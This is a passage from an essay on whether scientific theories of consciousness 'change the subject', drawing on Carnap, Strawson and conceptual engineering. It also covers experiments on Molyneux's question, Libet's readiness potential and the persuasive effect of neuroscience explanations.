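- **Similarity.** People can use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one. Things that feel warmer usually do have a higher temperature.
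- **Exactness.** The new concept has explicit rules. Physicists can define temperature by what thermometers show, and can then distinguish temperatures that feel the same.
- **Fruitfulness.** The new concept appears in general laws. Temperature appears in the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, where P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas, R a constant and T the temperature measured from absolute zero.
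- **Simplicity.** The rules for the concept and the laws that contain it are simple. This matters mainly for choosing between concepts that do well on the other three criteria.

Carnap allowed a new concept to differ considerably from the old one. People once counted whales as fish, but biologists found it more useful to exclude them. Fishmongers can keep the older concept because it suits their purposes.

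### Strawson's sighing man

P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that explication does not solve typical philosophical problems about everyday concepts. He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the workings of the human heart. Strawson wrote that to lay down rules for a scientific concept is "to change the subject". His example is relevant to the dispute about consciousness because some optimists say that nothing about the heart needed explaining once biologists knew how it worked, yet physiology would not give this man the understanding he wants.

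Carnap replied that everyday language is like a pocketknife, crude but useful for many purposes. A bacteriologist who needs very thin slices of tissue uses a microtome, a special cutting instrument, and nobody accuses him of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife correctly. Carnap also thought that many philosophical problems arise only because everyday language is imprecise, and he saw no loss if they disappeared when people used a better language.

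In *Explication Defended*, Maher (2007) agrees with Carnap's method but not with this reply. Nobody criticises the bacteriologist for using a microtome instead of a pocketknife, because his problem was not about the pocketknife. But someone puzzled by an everyday concept is like a person who wants to know how to use a pocketknife, and a microtome won't help her.

Maher thinks that explication can still help her indirectly. If she wants to know whether an everyday sentence is true, she can write an exact version and find out whether that is true. She may discover along the way that the original sentence was ambiguous or incomplete. If the exact concepts have matched the everyday ones in other cases, the result also gives her some reason to expect the same answer to her original question. She may also be able to translate the proof back into everyday words and see whether it still convinces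 her.

Schroeder and Preston (2019), in *Explication, Description and Enlightenment*, doubt that replacing an everyday concept with an exact one helps to answer questions about the everyday one. If the two concepts differ a good deal, we may learn nothing about the everyday one from a proof about the exact one. If they hardly differ, the exact concept is unnecessary, because one could argue directly from the everyday one.

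This overlooks how much one can learn from finding that a word needs two replacements. In Carnap's own work on the concept of confirmation, evidence E can confirm a hypothesis H in either of two senses:

P(H given E) > t

P(H given E) > P(H)

Here P is probability and t is some high threshold. Evidence confirms a hypothesis in the first sense if it leaves the hypothesis likely to be true, and in the second if it makes the hypothesis more likely than before. If a positive test raises the probability that a patient has a rare disease from 0.1 to 2 per cent, it confirms the diagnosis in the second sense but not the first. Carl Hempel had shown that several plausible principles about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* explains that Carnap avoided this absurd result by showing that some of the principles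 hold for one sense and some for the other. An exact concept can sometimes show where an everyday argument went wrong, as Block's distinction between experience and access did for arguments about blindsight.

Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, argues that Strawson allowed that it may help to compare an everyday concept with an exact model of it, but objected to replacing the concept that caused the puzzle with one designed for science.

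In Pinder's illustration, a plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Nothing can be both warm and cold, and there seems to be no reason to say that only one person is wrong. So it seems to follow that the plate is neither, which is hard to accept. If we replace "warm" and "cold" with high and low temperature, the puzzle disappears, because a thermometer can show that one of them is mistaken about the temperature. But we have only stopped using the words that led to the puzzle, and we still don't know what was wrong with the original argument or why it seemed convincing.

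The objection that a scientific answer changes the subject is narrower than people usually think. Pinder finds that it applies when the new concept no longer gives rise to the puzzle and completely replaces the old one in the discussion. A neuroscientist who talks about both global availability and experience can still ask how the two are related, so she has not changed the subject. She would change it if she started using "experience" to mean global availability and then treated the old question as answered.

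### Three accounts of what keeps a subject the same

Pinder adds that it matters what a philosophical problem is about. It may be about a concept, the thing in the world that the concept picks out, or how best to classify a range of things. Philosophers who disagree about when a scientist has changed the subject often disagree about which of these the problem concerns.

Frank Jackson thinks the everyday concept determines what would count as an answer. He compares philosophers to bounty hunters, who are looking for a man, not a poster, but won't get far if they ignore the description on the poster. To find out what a concept requires, Jackson asks which possible cases people would apply it to. He allows some revision, as long as the new concept stays close enough to the old one. Thomasson, in *A Pragmatic Method for Conceptual Ethics*, classes him with Strawson as a philosopher who describes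 the concepts people have.

If the everyday concept of experience is a concept of how things feel, Jackson's account favours Chalmers, because a neuroscientist who explains only what the brain does would be changing the subject. But Dennett thinks that a full explanation of what the brain does would cover everything that people have good reason to call experience. On Jackson's account, both should consult the everyday concept, and their dispute is largely about what that concept includes.

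Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam gave samples a larger role. On their view, people use "water" for the stuff in lakes and rivers, and for anything else of the same kind, whether or not they know what kind it is. Putnam imagined a planet whose lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. He held that this liquid would not be water, and would not have been water even in 1750, when no chemist could have told the difference. So when chemists discovered that water is H2O, they learned more about what people had been discussing all along. They could even find that some of the samples were not water, just as they found that the fool's gold people had taken for gold was not gold.

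Some philosophers and scientists hope to study consciousness in the same way, as a natural kind, a grouping that exists in nature whatever people think about it. They begin with samples of it instead of a definition. An essay on Closer To Truth, for example, asks readers to consider their visual experience of the text and then pinch the back of their hand. *Against the Search for a General Theory of Consciousness* describes the target of current research as a feature of the world that words like "experience" and "awareness" have helped us "triangulate".

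Researchers can look for signs of consciousness that go together in the clear cases. People who consciously see a picture can describe it, use it for unexpected purposes and remember it after a delay. If these abilities come and go together when experimenters mask the picture or distract the viewer, a single mechanism probably produces them. Researchers can then use the mechanism to decide unclear cases. In 2010 the philosophers Nicholas Shea and Tim Bayne defended this method for patients in a vegetative state. If such a patient had the mechanism, doctors could conclude that she was conscious even if she showed none of the usual signs. This would not change the meaning of "conscious", just as chemists did not change the meaning of "gold" when they excluded fool's gold.

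This is probably the best defence of letting neuroscientists correct everyday judgements about consciousness, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that every sample belongs to many kinds. A healthy person's experience of red is an example of broadcasting, recurrent processing and activity in living cells, so pointing to it does not determine which of these "experience" refers to. Water also belongs to several kinds, including liquids and solvents, but chemists already knew roughly what sort of similarity they were looking for. The second weakness follows from Kripke's own argument about pain. A discovery about mechanism might show that someone's report of pain was false, but if what she has feels like pain to her, no such discovery could show that it isn't pain.

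Patricia Churchland expects concepts to change as science does. People once thought of burning wood, the sun and lightning as kinds of fire. Scientists found that wood burns by combining with oxygen, the sun shines because of nuclear fusion, and lightning is an electrical discharge. They also found that rusting, which nobody had thought of as fire, is a slow reaction with oxygen, like burning wood. Nobody could have arrived at this classification by studying the old concept. Churchland thinks neuroscientists may likewise divide what we now call consciousness into several things, or group part of it with something that seems unrelated today.

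She is right that people who insisted on the old concept of fire would have learned less. But scientists who stopped classing the sun as a fire still had to explain why it is hot and bright, and nuclear fusion explains that. If neuroscientists divide up consciousness, they too will have to account for the things that puzzled people, such as the way a burn feels.

### Staying on topic without solving the problem

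Philosophers now often discuss Strawson's objection in connection with conceptual engineering, which aims to improve concepts rather than just describe them. Herman Cappelen defends the project by arguing that a topic can stay the same even when the meaning of a word changes. Belleri, in *'You're changing the subject'*, illustrates Cappelen's idea with two people who say that Charles is old. One means old for a golfer and the other means old for a king, but a third person could truthfully report that they said the same thing. By this standard, a workspace theorist and a dualist can both be talking about consciousness.

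Sundell (2020), in *Changing the Subject*, grants that this works against critics who rely on everyday judgements about whether two people are discussing the same topic. It does not work against critics who state the objection in theoretical terms. Chalmers, for instance, could agree that he and Dehaene are both talking about consciousness, but he would still say that a theory of broadcasting does not answer his question.

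*The Old Problem Problem (2026)* describes a deeper objection, that conceptual engineers may leave the original problem unsolved even if they keep to the subject. The paper defends a reply as part of a pluralist view of conceptual engineering. But arguments about topics tend to miss the possibility that the objection identifies. For example, a doctor who is asked why a patient has a fever, and who answers with an exact temperature reading, has stayed on the subject without explaining the fever.

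Belleri doubts that anyone can win an argument about whether the subject has stayed the same, because "subject" has a loose sense and a strict one. Marriage in the 1950s and marriage today are the same subject if we describe both broadly, as a union between adults who take on certain commitments, but different subjects if we include the laws and customs of each period. A reformer can always choose the broad description and her critic the narrow one. Belleri concludes that we can dismiss the objection that a reformer has changed the subject, at least in its current forms, but still take some practical warnings from it. When a word changes its meaning, people may misunderstand one another, and a question asked in the old sense may go unanswered. Belleri points out in an earlier paper that this can happen even if nobody set out to change the word's meaning.

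### Four tests

Readers of a theory of consciousness can check for these difficulties directly, without first deciding what makes two subjects the same. The following four tests are a synthesis of the arguments above, and none of the philosophers discussed here proposed them as a set:

- **Does the answer still cover the cases that first raised the question?** Carnap's criterion of similarity requires this in most cases, and so does an account based on samples. A theory may drop a few cases, as biologists dropped whales from the fish, but it should say why.
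- **Does the original question stay open?** Someone who understands and accepts the answer may still be able to ask what she asked before.
- **Does the key word keep one meaning throughout the argument?** If "conscious" means "experienced" in the introduction and "available for report" in the conclusion, the conclusion doesn't follow.
- **Do the researchers announce any redefinition?** If they do, readers can judge for themselves whether the new concept serves the old purpose.

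Temperature does well on three of these tests as a replacement for warmth, but it does not solve the puzzle about Jessica and Luke. Physicists were not trying to solve it, so this is not a fault in physics.

The second test is the hardest to apply to consciousness, because the rival views disagree about the result. Chalmers thinks the question stays open after any physical explanation. Papineau thinks it only seems to stay open, because people cannot get rid of the intuition that dualism is true. Failing this test therefore does not refute a theory, but its supporters need an argument beyond an account of the mechanism to show that the question is closed.

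The tests also help to separate the five strategies that Chalmers found in scientific work on consciousness:

| Strategy | What the researchers do | Does it change the subject? |
|---|---|---|
| Explain something else | They set experience aside and study, for example, how people report their mental states | No, if they say so |
| Deny the phenomenon | They say that nothing is left to explain after the functions | Openly, if they argue that the old question was mistaken, but not if they quietly use "experience" for the ability to discriminate and report |
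| Claim full success | They present a model of some function and say that it explains experience | Often, at the step from the function to the experience |
| Explain the structure of experience | They show why experiences resemble and differ from one another as they do | No, but they answer only part of the question |
| Isolate the substrate | They find which brain process goes with experience | No, but they leave open why it does |

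Chalmers's only objections to the first strategy, explaining something other than experience, were that it is relatively unambitious and that readers can misunderstand the results. He called the fourth, explaining the structure of experience, promising. He considered the fifth, isolating the substrate of experience, reasonable but incomplete. A paper is a bait-and-switch if it is presented as explaining experience itself, which is the third strategy, but only carries out the first.

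To prevent this, he suggested using "consciousness" only for experience, and "awareness" for the functions that go with it. This would make the third test easy to pass. But functionalists have good reason to refuse, since separate words suggest that experience is distinct from these functions, which they deny. A fairer rule would let them use "consciousness" as they like but require them to defend the claim that experience is a function when they rely on it.

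### Five theories put to the tests

**40-hertz binding.** Crick and Koch used the word "consciousness" in their title but said openly what they were leaving out. In an interview, Koch proposed to forget about subjective feelings for the time being and offered a substitute he called visual awareness. His example was someone who looks at a cappuccino, can say that it is a cup with some liquid in it, and can take it when another person hands it to her. Crick and Koch therefore disclosed the change of subject, but their theory leaves the original question open. It also may not cover the right cases if the brain binds information unconsciously too. Its defenders can answer that the aim was to find the substrate, and that nobody could sensibly ask why a process comes with experience before knowing which process it is.

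Global workspace theory does not change the subject as an account of how information becomes available for thought and speech. It comes close when Dehaene says that global availability is what we experience as a conscious state, because that claim turns a theory of access into a theory of experience. He says this openly, and he expects the original question about experience to fade, but it still seems unanswered to many people who understand the theory. The theory may also leave out some of the original cases of experience, such as the letters that Sperling's volunteers said they saw but could not name, although Cohen and Dennett deny that people experienced those letters.

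In his attention schema theory, Graziano replaces the question of why people have experiences with the question of why they are so sure that they have them. He states this change more clearly than almost anyone else in the field. His theory could explain everything people say about their pains, but a realist will object that it leaves out the pains themselves. Its defenders reply that the original question contained a false assumption, like the question of how a magician saws a woman in half. If they are right, correcting the question was the only honest way to answer it. Tests of the theory can't show whether they are right, because that depends on whether pains as the realist conceives of them exist.

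**Recurrent processing.** Of the five proposals, Lamme's comes closest to an explication in Carnap's sense. He keeps the clear cases, uses a fruitful scientific category to decide the unclear ones, and says he is doing so. But his proposal may fail the third test. He first uses "conscious" for what people plainly see and report, and later for whatever involves recurrent signals. If the second use is a definition, his claim that the volunteers experienced the squares they denied seeing is true by definition, and we learn nothing from it about what it was like for them. Lamme can reply that the link between consciousness and recurrent signals is a discovery about a natural kind, like the discovery that whales are mammals. He then needs evidence that recurrent processing is the right kind, and the clear cases can't provide it because they fit the workspace theory equally well.

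Tononi and his colleagues begin integrated information theory with experience, so they can't be accused of ignoring it. They risk changing the subject when they move from experience to physical systems. In the axiom, "unified" means that a woman does not see the left side of her bedroom separately from the right. In the matching requirement for physical systems, it means that cutting the system in two would change what it does next. These are different properties, and the theory's defenders need a reason to think that the second accompanies the first. They reply that they state this step openly and do not claim to have deduced it, which is a fair answer to the charge of changing the subject.

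The subject tends to change when these researchers, or others, summarise the work and describe "a theory of how information becomes reportable" as "a theory of consciousness". None of the researchers simply substitutes one for the other, at least in their more careful statements.

### Lau's charge

Researchers can also change the subject through their choice of experiment, even if their definitions are clear. In *The End of Consciousness*, the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau argues that his field keeps confusing subjective experience with perception and cognition in general. As a result, he says, much current research is "conceptually off-target", and scientists can present their personal worldviews as if the evidence supported them. He thinks this is especially harmful in consciousness research because media attention there affects funding and editorial decisions, and therefore jobs and peer review.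 He is not optimistic that anyone can fix this.

Lau calls the essay a personal reflection, and his claims about funding are harder to check than his claims about the research. The confusion he describes is easy to find in the masking experiments his team criticised. An experimenter who compares seen with unseen digits and calls the difference "the neural correlate of consciousness" may have found the neural correlate of processing digits well. The third test is meant to catch this mistake of asking about one thing and measuring another.

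Chalmers complains that researchers have failed to explain why there is experience. Lau wants them to study experience in the first place, and better experiments could meet much of his complaint. Boly reports that many researchers now use the Perceptual Awareness Scale, on which volunteers rate how clearly they experienced a stimulus, usually in four steps from no experience to a clear image. These ratings are closer to what Lau wants measured than a test of whether the volunteer can name the digit. But people usually name a digit more accurately when they see it more clearly, so experimenters who use the scale still need to compare conditions in which volunteers perform equally well, as Lau's team recommends.

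## Two other philosophical questions taken to the laboratory

Scientists have also run experiments on philosophical questions about perception and free will. These experiments are simpler than most experiments on consciousness, so it is easier to see which part of each question they answer.

### Molyneux's question

In 1688 the Irish scientist William Molyneux wrote to the philosopher John Locke about a hypothetical man, born blind, who had learned to tell a globe from a cube by touch. If the man gained his sight, could he tell which was which just by looking?

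Locke never answered that letter, but he printed a later version of the question in 1694. Molyneux thought the man would fail, and Locke agreed. They reasoned that the man knows how a corner feels when it presses on his hand, but has not yet learned what something that feels that way looks like.

This is a prediction about what a patient would do, so the question was partly empirical from the start. Philosophers cared about the answer because they thought it would reveal something about ideas. *Many Molyneux Questions* describes the issue as whether people have a single idea of a sphere for both sight and touch, or a separate idea for each sense. George Berkeley, who thought the ideas of sight and touch had nothing in common, also expected the man to fail. Leibniz expected him to succeed if he had time to get used to seeing.

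In 1728 the surgeon William Cheselden described a boy of about thirteen whose cataracts he had pushed aside. At first the boy thought that everything he saw was touching his eyes. Berkeley took this as confirmation of his view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molyneux's Problem*, Voltaire, Diderot and others found the case ambiguous, partly because the boy might have needed time to recover from the operation.

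Richard Held and his colleagues published a much better test in 2011. They tested five patients in India, aged 8 to 17, who had been blind from birth because of cataracts or clouded corneas. Before treatment, none could make out shapes. Within two days of an operation on the first eye, each patient examined an object from a children's set of shapes, then chose between that object and a different one. The objects were large so blurred vision would matter less.

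The patients were right 98 per cent of the time when they felt the first object and then the two choices, and 92 per cent of the time when they did the whole task by sight. When they felt the first object and had to pick it out by sight, they were right only 58 per cent of the time, and guessing would have given 50.

The researchers later retested three of the patients, two within a week and the third after four and a half months. They used new objects and had given the patients no training, but the patients now chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time, according to Discover's *When the Blind Can Suddenly See*. Since the objects were new, the patients must have learned something general, such as what a corner looks like.

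The philosopher John Schwenkler doubted that the first test was fair. The patients could match one seen object to another, but they might have done so by counting lines, say, without seeing either object as a solid shape. Someone who cannot yet see a cube as a cube will fail the test whether or not sight and touch share an idea of it. Schwenkler suggested two ways to improve the experiment, but *Obstacles to Testing Molyneux's Question Empirically* criticizes one and reports that another critic had already rejected the other.

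A completely fair test may be impossible. People normally learn to see shapes well by moving around and handling things, so by the time a patient sees well enough to be tested, she has probably had many chances to connect how shapes look with how they feel.

Newborn animals avoid some of these difficulties because their visual systems are ready to use. In 2024 Elisabetta Versace and her colleagues kept newly hatched chicks in the dark with either smooth or pointed objects. When the lights came on, the chicks could recognise by sight the kind of object they had touched. Some experiments suggest that human newborns can also recognise by sight a shape they have felt, though other researchers have had trouble repeating one of the best-known results. So the answer for chicks seems to be yes, and Held's patients may have failed partly because of their years of blindness.

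Even a perfect test would not settle the question about ideas. *Investigating what felt shapes look like* explains that, on the standard reading, a patient who recognised the cube at once must be relying on something its look and feel have in common, because she has had no chance to learn the connection. But she might have two separate ideas and an inborn link between them, and so might the chicks. She could also have a single idea of a cube and still fail, if her visual system needed a few days before it could use that idea. Held's experiment answers fairly well the question Locke printed, about what a patient can do at first sight. It supports Locke's view of ideas only if one assumes that a shared idea would work immediately, which Leibniz would have denied.

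### Libet's clock

Scientists needed an argument to connect free will with an experiment, because whether people have it is not a question about what someone would do in a test. In 1965, Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke found that a slow change in voltage at the top of the head, called the readiness potential, begins about a second before people move of their own accord. Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, asked when people become aware of intending to move.

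Their five volunteers watched a spot of light that went round a clock face every 2.56 seconds, and flicked their fingers or wrist whenever they felt like it. The researchers asked them to let the urge come by itself, without planning. After each movement, the volunteers said where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. To bring out the readiness potential, the researchers averaged the recordings from 40 movements, lined up at the moment when the muscle became active. Libet (1999), in *Do We Have Free Will?*, gives these average times:

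| Event | Time before the muscle became active |
|---|---|
| The readiness potential begins, when volunteers had done some planning | About 1,050 milliseconds |
| The readiness potential begins, when they had done none | About 550 milliseconds |
| Volunteers first notice wanting to move | About 200 milliseconds |

As a check, the volunteers used the same clock to time a weak electric pulse to the hand. They placed it about 50 milliseconds too early, so Libet corrected the time of the urge to about 150 milliseconds before the movement. That put the start of the readiness potential 400 milliseconds before the urge, and he concluded that the brain begins a voluntary act before the person knows she wants to perform it.

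Libet thought his results left room for free will, because people could still use the last fraction of a second to veto the movement. His volunteers sometimes reported an urge they had not acted on, and when he had people plan a movement for a set time and then cancel it, a large readiness potential still appeared. He suggested that the veto, unlike the urge, might not have an unconscious cause, but his only support for this was the lack of evidence against it.

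Several neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers went further and thought the conscious self could only confirm what the brain had already determined, according to *Progress and ongoing conceptual challenges "on the way to integrative human neuroscience"*. In 2026 *Superstitious conditioning shapes the illusory experience of free will under causal determinism* still described the early brain activity as a sign that the action was inevitable, although it mentioned criticisms of the experiment. The cancelled movements count against this. *Free will beyond confusion* points out that the brain can start preparing a movement that never happens.

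### A rise that averaging may produce

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that the readiness potential might not be the start of anything. (This is the same Dehaene who developed workspace theory.) They supposed that activity in the brain's movement system drifts up and down, and that a person moves when it crosses a threshold. If x is the level of activity, then in each short interval Δt

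change in x = (I − kx)Δt + noise

I is a weak, steady push that comes from knowing one is supposed to move at some point. The term kx is a leak, which pulls the activity x back down more strongly the higher it gets. Without random noise, x would settle at I/k, a little below the threshold, so the noise largely determines when the person moves.

Activity in this model takes time to rise and fall, so it was probably already fairly high shortly before it crossed the threshold. Lining up many trials at the crossing and averaging backwards will therefore produce a smooth rise. Similarly, if a meteorologist took every time the temperature passed 30 degrees and averaged the hours before, she would find a steady warming. She would be wrong to infer that something had decided on 30 degrees when the warming began, because on other days the temperature rose just as much and then fell again.

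The researchers chose the model's settings to match how long volunteers waited before moving. With the same settings, the model closely reproduced the early part of the readiness potential. A new prediction of the model was that people should respond fastest to a signal when their activity happens to be near the threshold already. To test this, the researchers played clicks at random moments and told volunteers to move as soon as they heard one. As predicted, a slow change like the readiness potential came before the clicks that led to the fastest responses, although the volunteers could not have known that a click was coming.

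On this account, the brain decides to move when activity crosses the threshold, about 150 milliseconds before the movement, which is roughly when people report the urge to move. Schurger and colleagues therefore called it "unfounded" to conclude that the decision comes well before the urge. But they said they had shown only that the readiness potential could come from random fluctuations, not that it does.

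Later results have been mixed. Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, found that recordings varied less from trial to trial in the lead-up to movements people chose to make, and that this drop was larger than before instructed movements. That suggests a consistent process of preparation, though the model can also explain the drop if the noise itself decreases before the movement. In January 2026 *Effects of Incremental Mechanical Load on Readiness Potential Amplitude During Voluntary Movement* reported that the readiness potential was larger when 28 volunteers bent their elbows against a heavier load. This is also easier to explain if the signal reflects preparation for a particular movement, but the result does not show when anyone decided to move.

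Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, did not use the clock. They played a tone at random moments while volunteers waited to press a key, and told them to stop any movement when they heard it and say whether they had been preparing one. In a similar earlier experiment, a readiness potential had appeared before the tone when people said yes. Gavenas and colleagues separated the trials in which volunteers were too close to moving to stop, and only those trials showed the build-up. So the early part of the readiness potential probably does not mark the start of a conscious intention. Libet could accept that, since he thought the early part was unconscious. The result does not show whether the early part is an unconscious decision or no decision at all. Gavenas and colleagues also note that a different model, in which activity climbs steadily at a speed that varies from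 trial to trial, can explain many of the same facts.

### From the timings to free will

To get from Libet's timings to the conclusion that nobody has free will, one needs at least four premises:

| Premise | Kind | How well it stands |
|---|---|---|
| The readiness potential begins before people are aware of wanting to move | Empirical | Well supported for averages, if people can time their urges reliably |
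| The brain has decided to move when the readiness potential begins | Partly empirical, partly conceptual | In serious doubt since 2012 |
| Other voluntary acts, such as accepting a job, begin in the same way | Empirical | Mostly untested |
| People act freely only if a conscious decision starts the act | Conceptual | Disputed, and Libet himself rejected it |

The second premise is partly conceptual because it depends on what counts as a decision. If a decision is a commitment to move now, a gradual rise that may not lead to movement is not a decision. The argument also risks using "decision" in two senses, which is one sign that the subject has changed. In the second premise it means a brain event that the person may be unaware of, and in the fourth it means something she is aware of doing.

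Libet defended the third premise by pointing out that physicists measured the charge of the electron in one system and found that the same value held everywhere. But electrons are all alike, whereas accepting a job differs from flicking a wrist in ways that seem to matter. A person can give reasons for accepting a job, but Libet asked his volunteers to move for no reason. *The performance of mind* adds that they had already made a conscious decision to move when they agreed to take part, so only the exact moment was left to settle.

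Supporters of the strong conclusion sometimes cite a 2008 brain-scanning experiment in which activity 7 to 10 seconds beforehand was used to predict which of two buttons a volunteer would press. The predictions were right only about 60 per cent of the time, which is enough to show that earlier activity influences the choice, but not that it determines the choice.

No recording could establish the fourth premise. Many philosophers think a person acts freely if she acts for her own reasons and nobody forces her, even if the process began before she was aware of it. Libet thought an unconscious choice could not be free, because we don't hold people responsible for what they do during an epileptic seizure. But someone having a seizure cannot stop even if she has an excellent reason to, and his volunteers could. If he had found that the urge came before the readiness potential, people who believe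 every event has a prior cause would have asked what caused the urge.

### The appeal of neuroscientific explanations

People may accept such arguments partly because mentioning brain research makes an explanation sound better than it is. In 2008 the psychologist Deena Skolnick Weisberg and her colleagues asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to another point of view. The bad one only restated the finding, saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some participants read versions that also mentioned brain scans and "frontal lobe brain circuitry", which added nothing to the explanation.

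The irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings of bad explanations among 81 people with no training and 22 students in a neuroscience course. It did not do so among 48 experts, who rated good explanations lower when the irrelevant neuroscience was included.

E. M. Bennett (not the Bennett who wrote with Hacker) and P. J. McLaughlin later combined 60 experiments on non-experts, with about 13,000 ratings and other judgements. On average, adding neuroscience raised the judgements by a quarter of a standard deviation, or a fifth when they left out eight unusual results. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random reader of the version with neuroscience would give a higher rating than a random reader of the other version about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if neuroscience made no difference. They also found signs that researchers had left some negative results unpublished,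 so the true effect may be smaller.

The effect is stronger on people's satisfaction and sense of understanding than on how convinced they are. Pictures of brains have very little effect. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, ran ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people and, after adding the data from the original study, estimated that a picture raised ratings by 0.07 points on a four-point scale. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, found that people prefer longer explanations, but that the neuroscience had an effect beyond that of length.

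A newer replication supports part of the original finding. In *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) collected online ratings from 430 people and found that irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mainly among less expert readers. They did not find that it helped bad explanations more than good ones. They had also tried one example on 887 biology and biochemistry students over many years, and these students rated the good explanation without neuroscience highest.

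These experiments were about ordinary psychological findings, so we can only guess whether the same thing happens when people read about consciousness. If it does, some readers who learn that experience occurs when the prefrontal cortex "ignites" will feel they understand more than they do. But the effect is too small, and too rare among experts, to explain why many neuroscientists think the hard problem will disappear.

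### Where the comparison with consciousness stops

Some questions about consciousness resemble Molyneux's. Cogitate, for example, tested whether the prefrontal cortex responds when a picture disappears. As with the newly sighted patients, drawing a philosophical conclusion from the result requires a further premise, and people tend to examine that premise closely only when they dislike the result.

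Libet's case suggests that it helps to write the premises down. It also suggests that clarifying a concept can lead to new experiments, whereas Bennett and Hacker mostly expect such clarification to get rid of questions. Schurger and colleagues complained that researchers often spoke of the brain "initiating" a movement without defining the term. They defined it as crossing a threshold, which led them to the experiment with the clicks.

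But anyone could see whether Held's patients had picked the right object, and nobody can check in the same way whether someone is having an experience. Libet could at least compare the time his volunteers gave for the electric pulse with the time he had delivered it. Locke and Leibniz also expected different things from a newly sighted man who had time to get used to seeing, or at least Leibniz had a definite expectation about him. Chalmers and Dehaene can expect the same recordings and reports and still disagree about whether these findings explain experience.

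If scientists knew how people come to act and everyone agreed on what freedom requires, there would arguably be nothing left to find out about free will. Chalmers and Dehaene disagree about whether the same would be true of consciousness.
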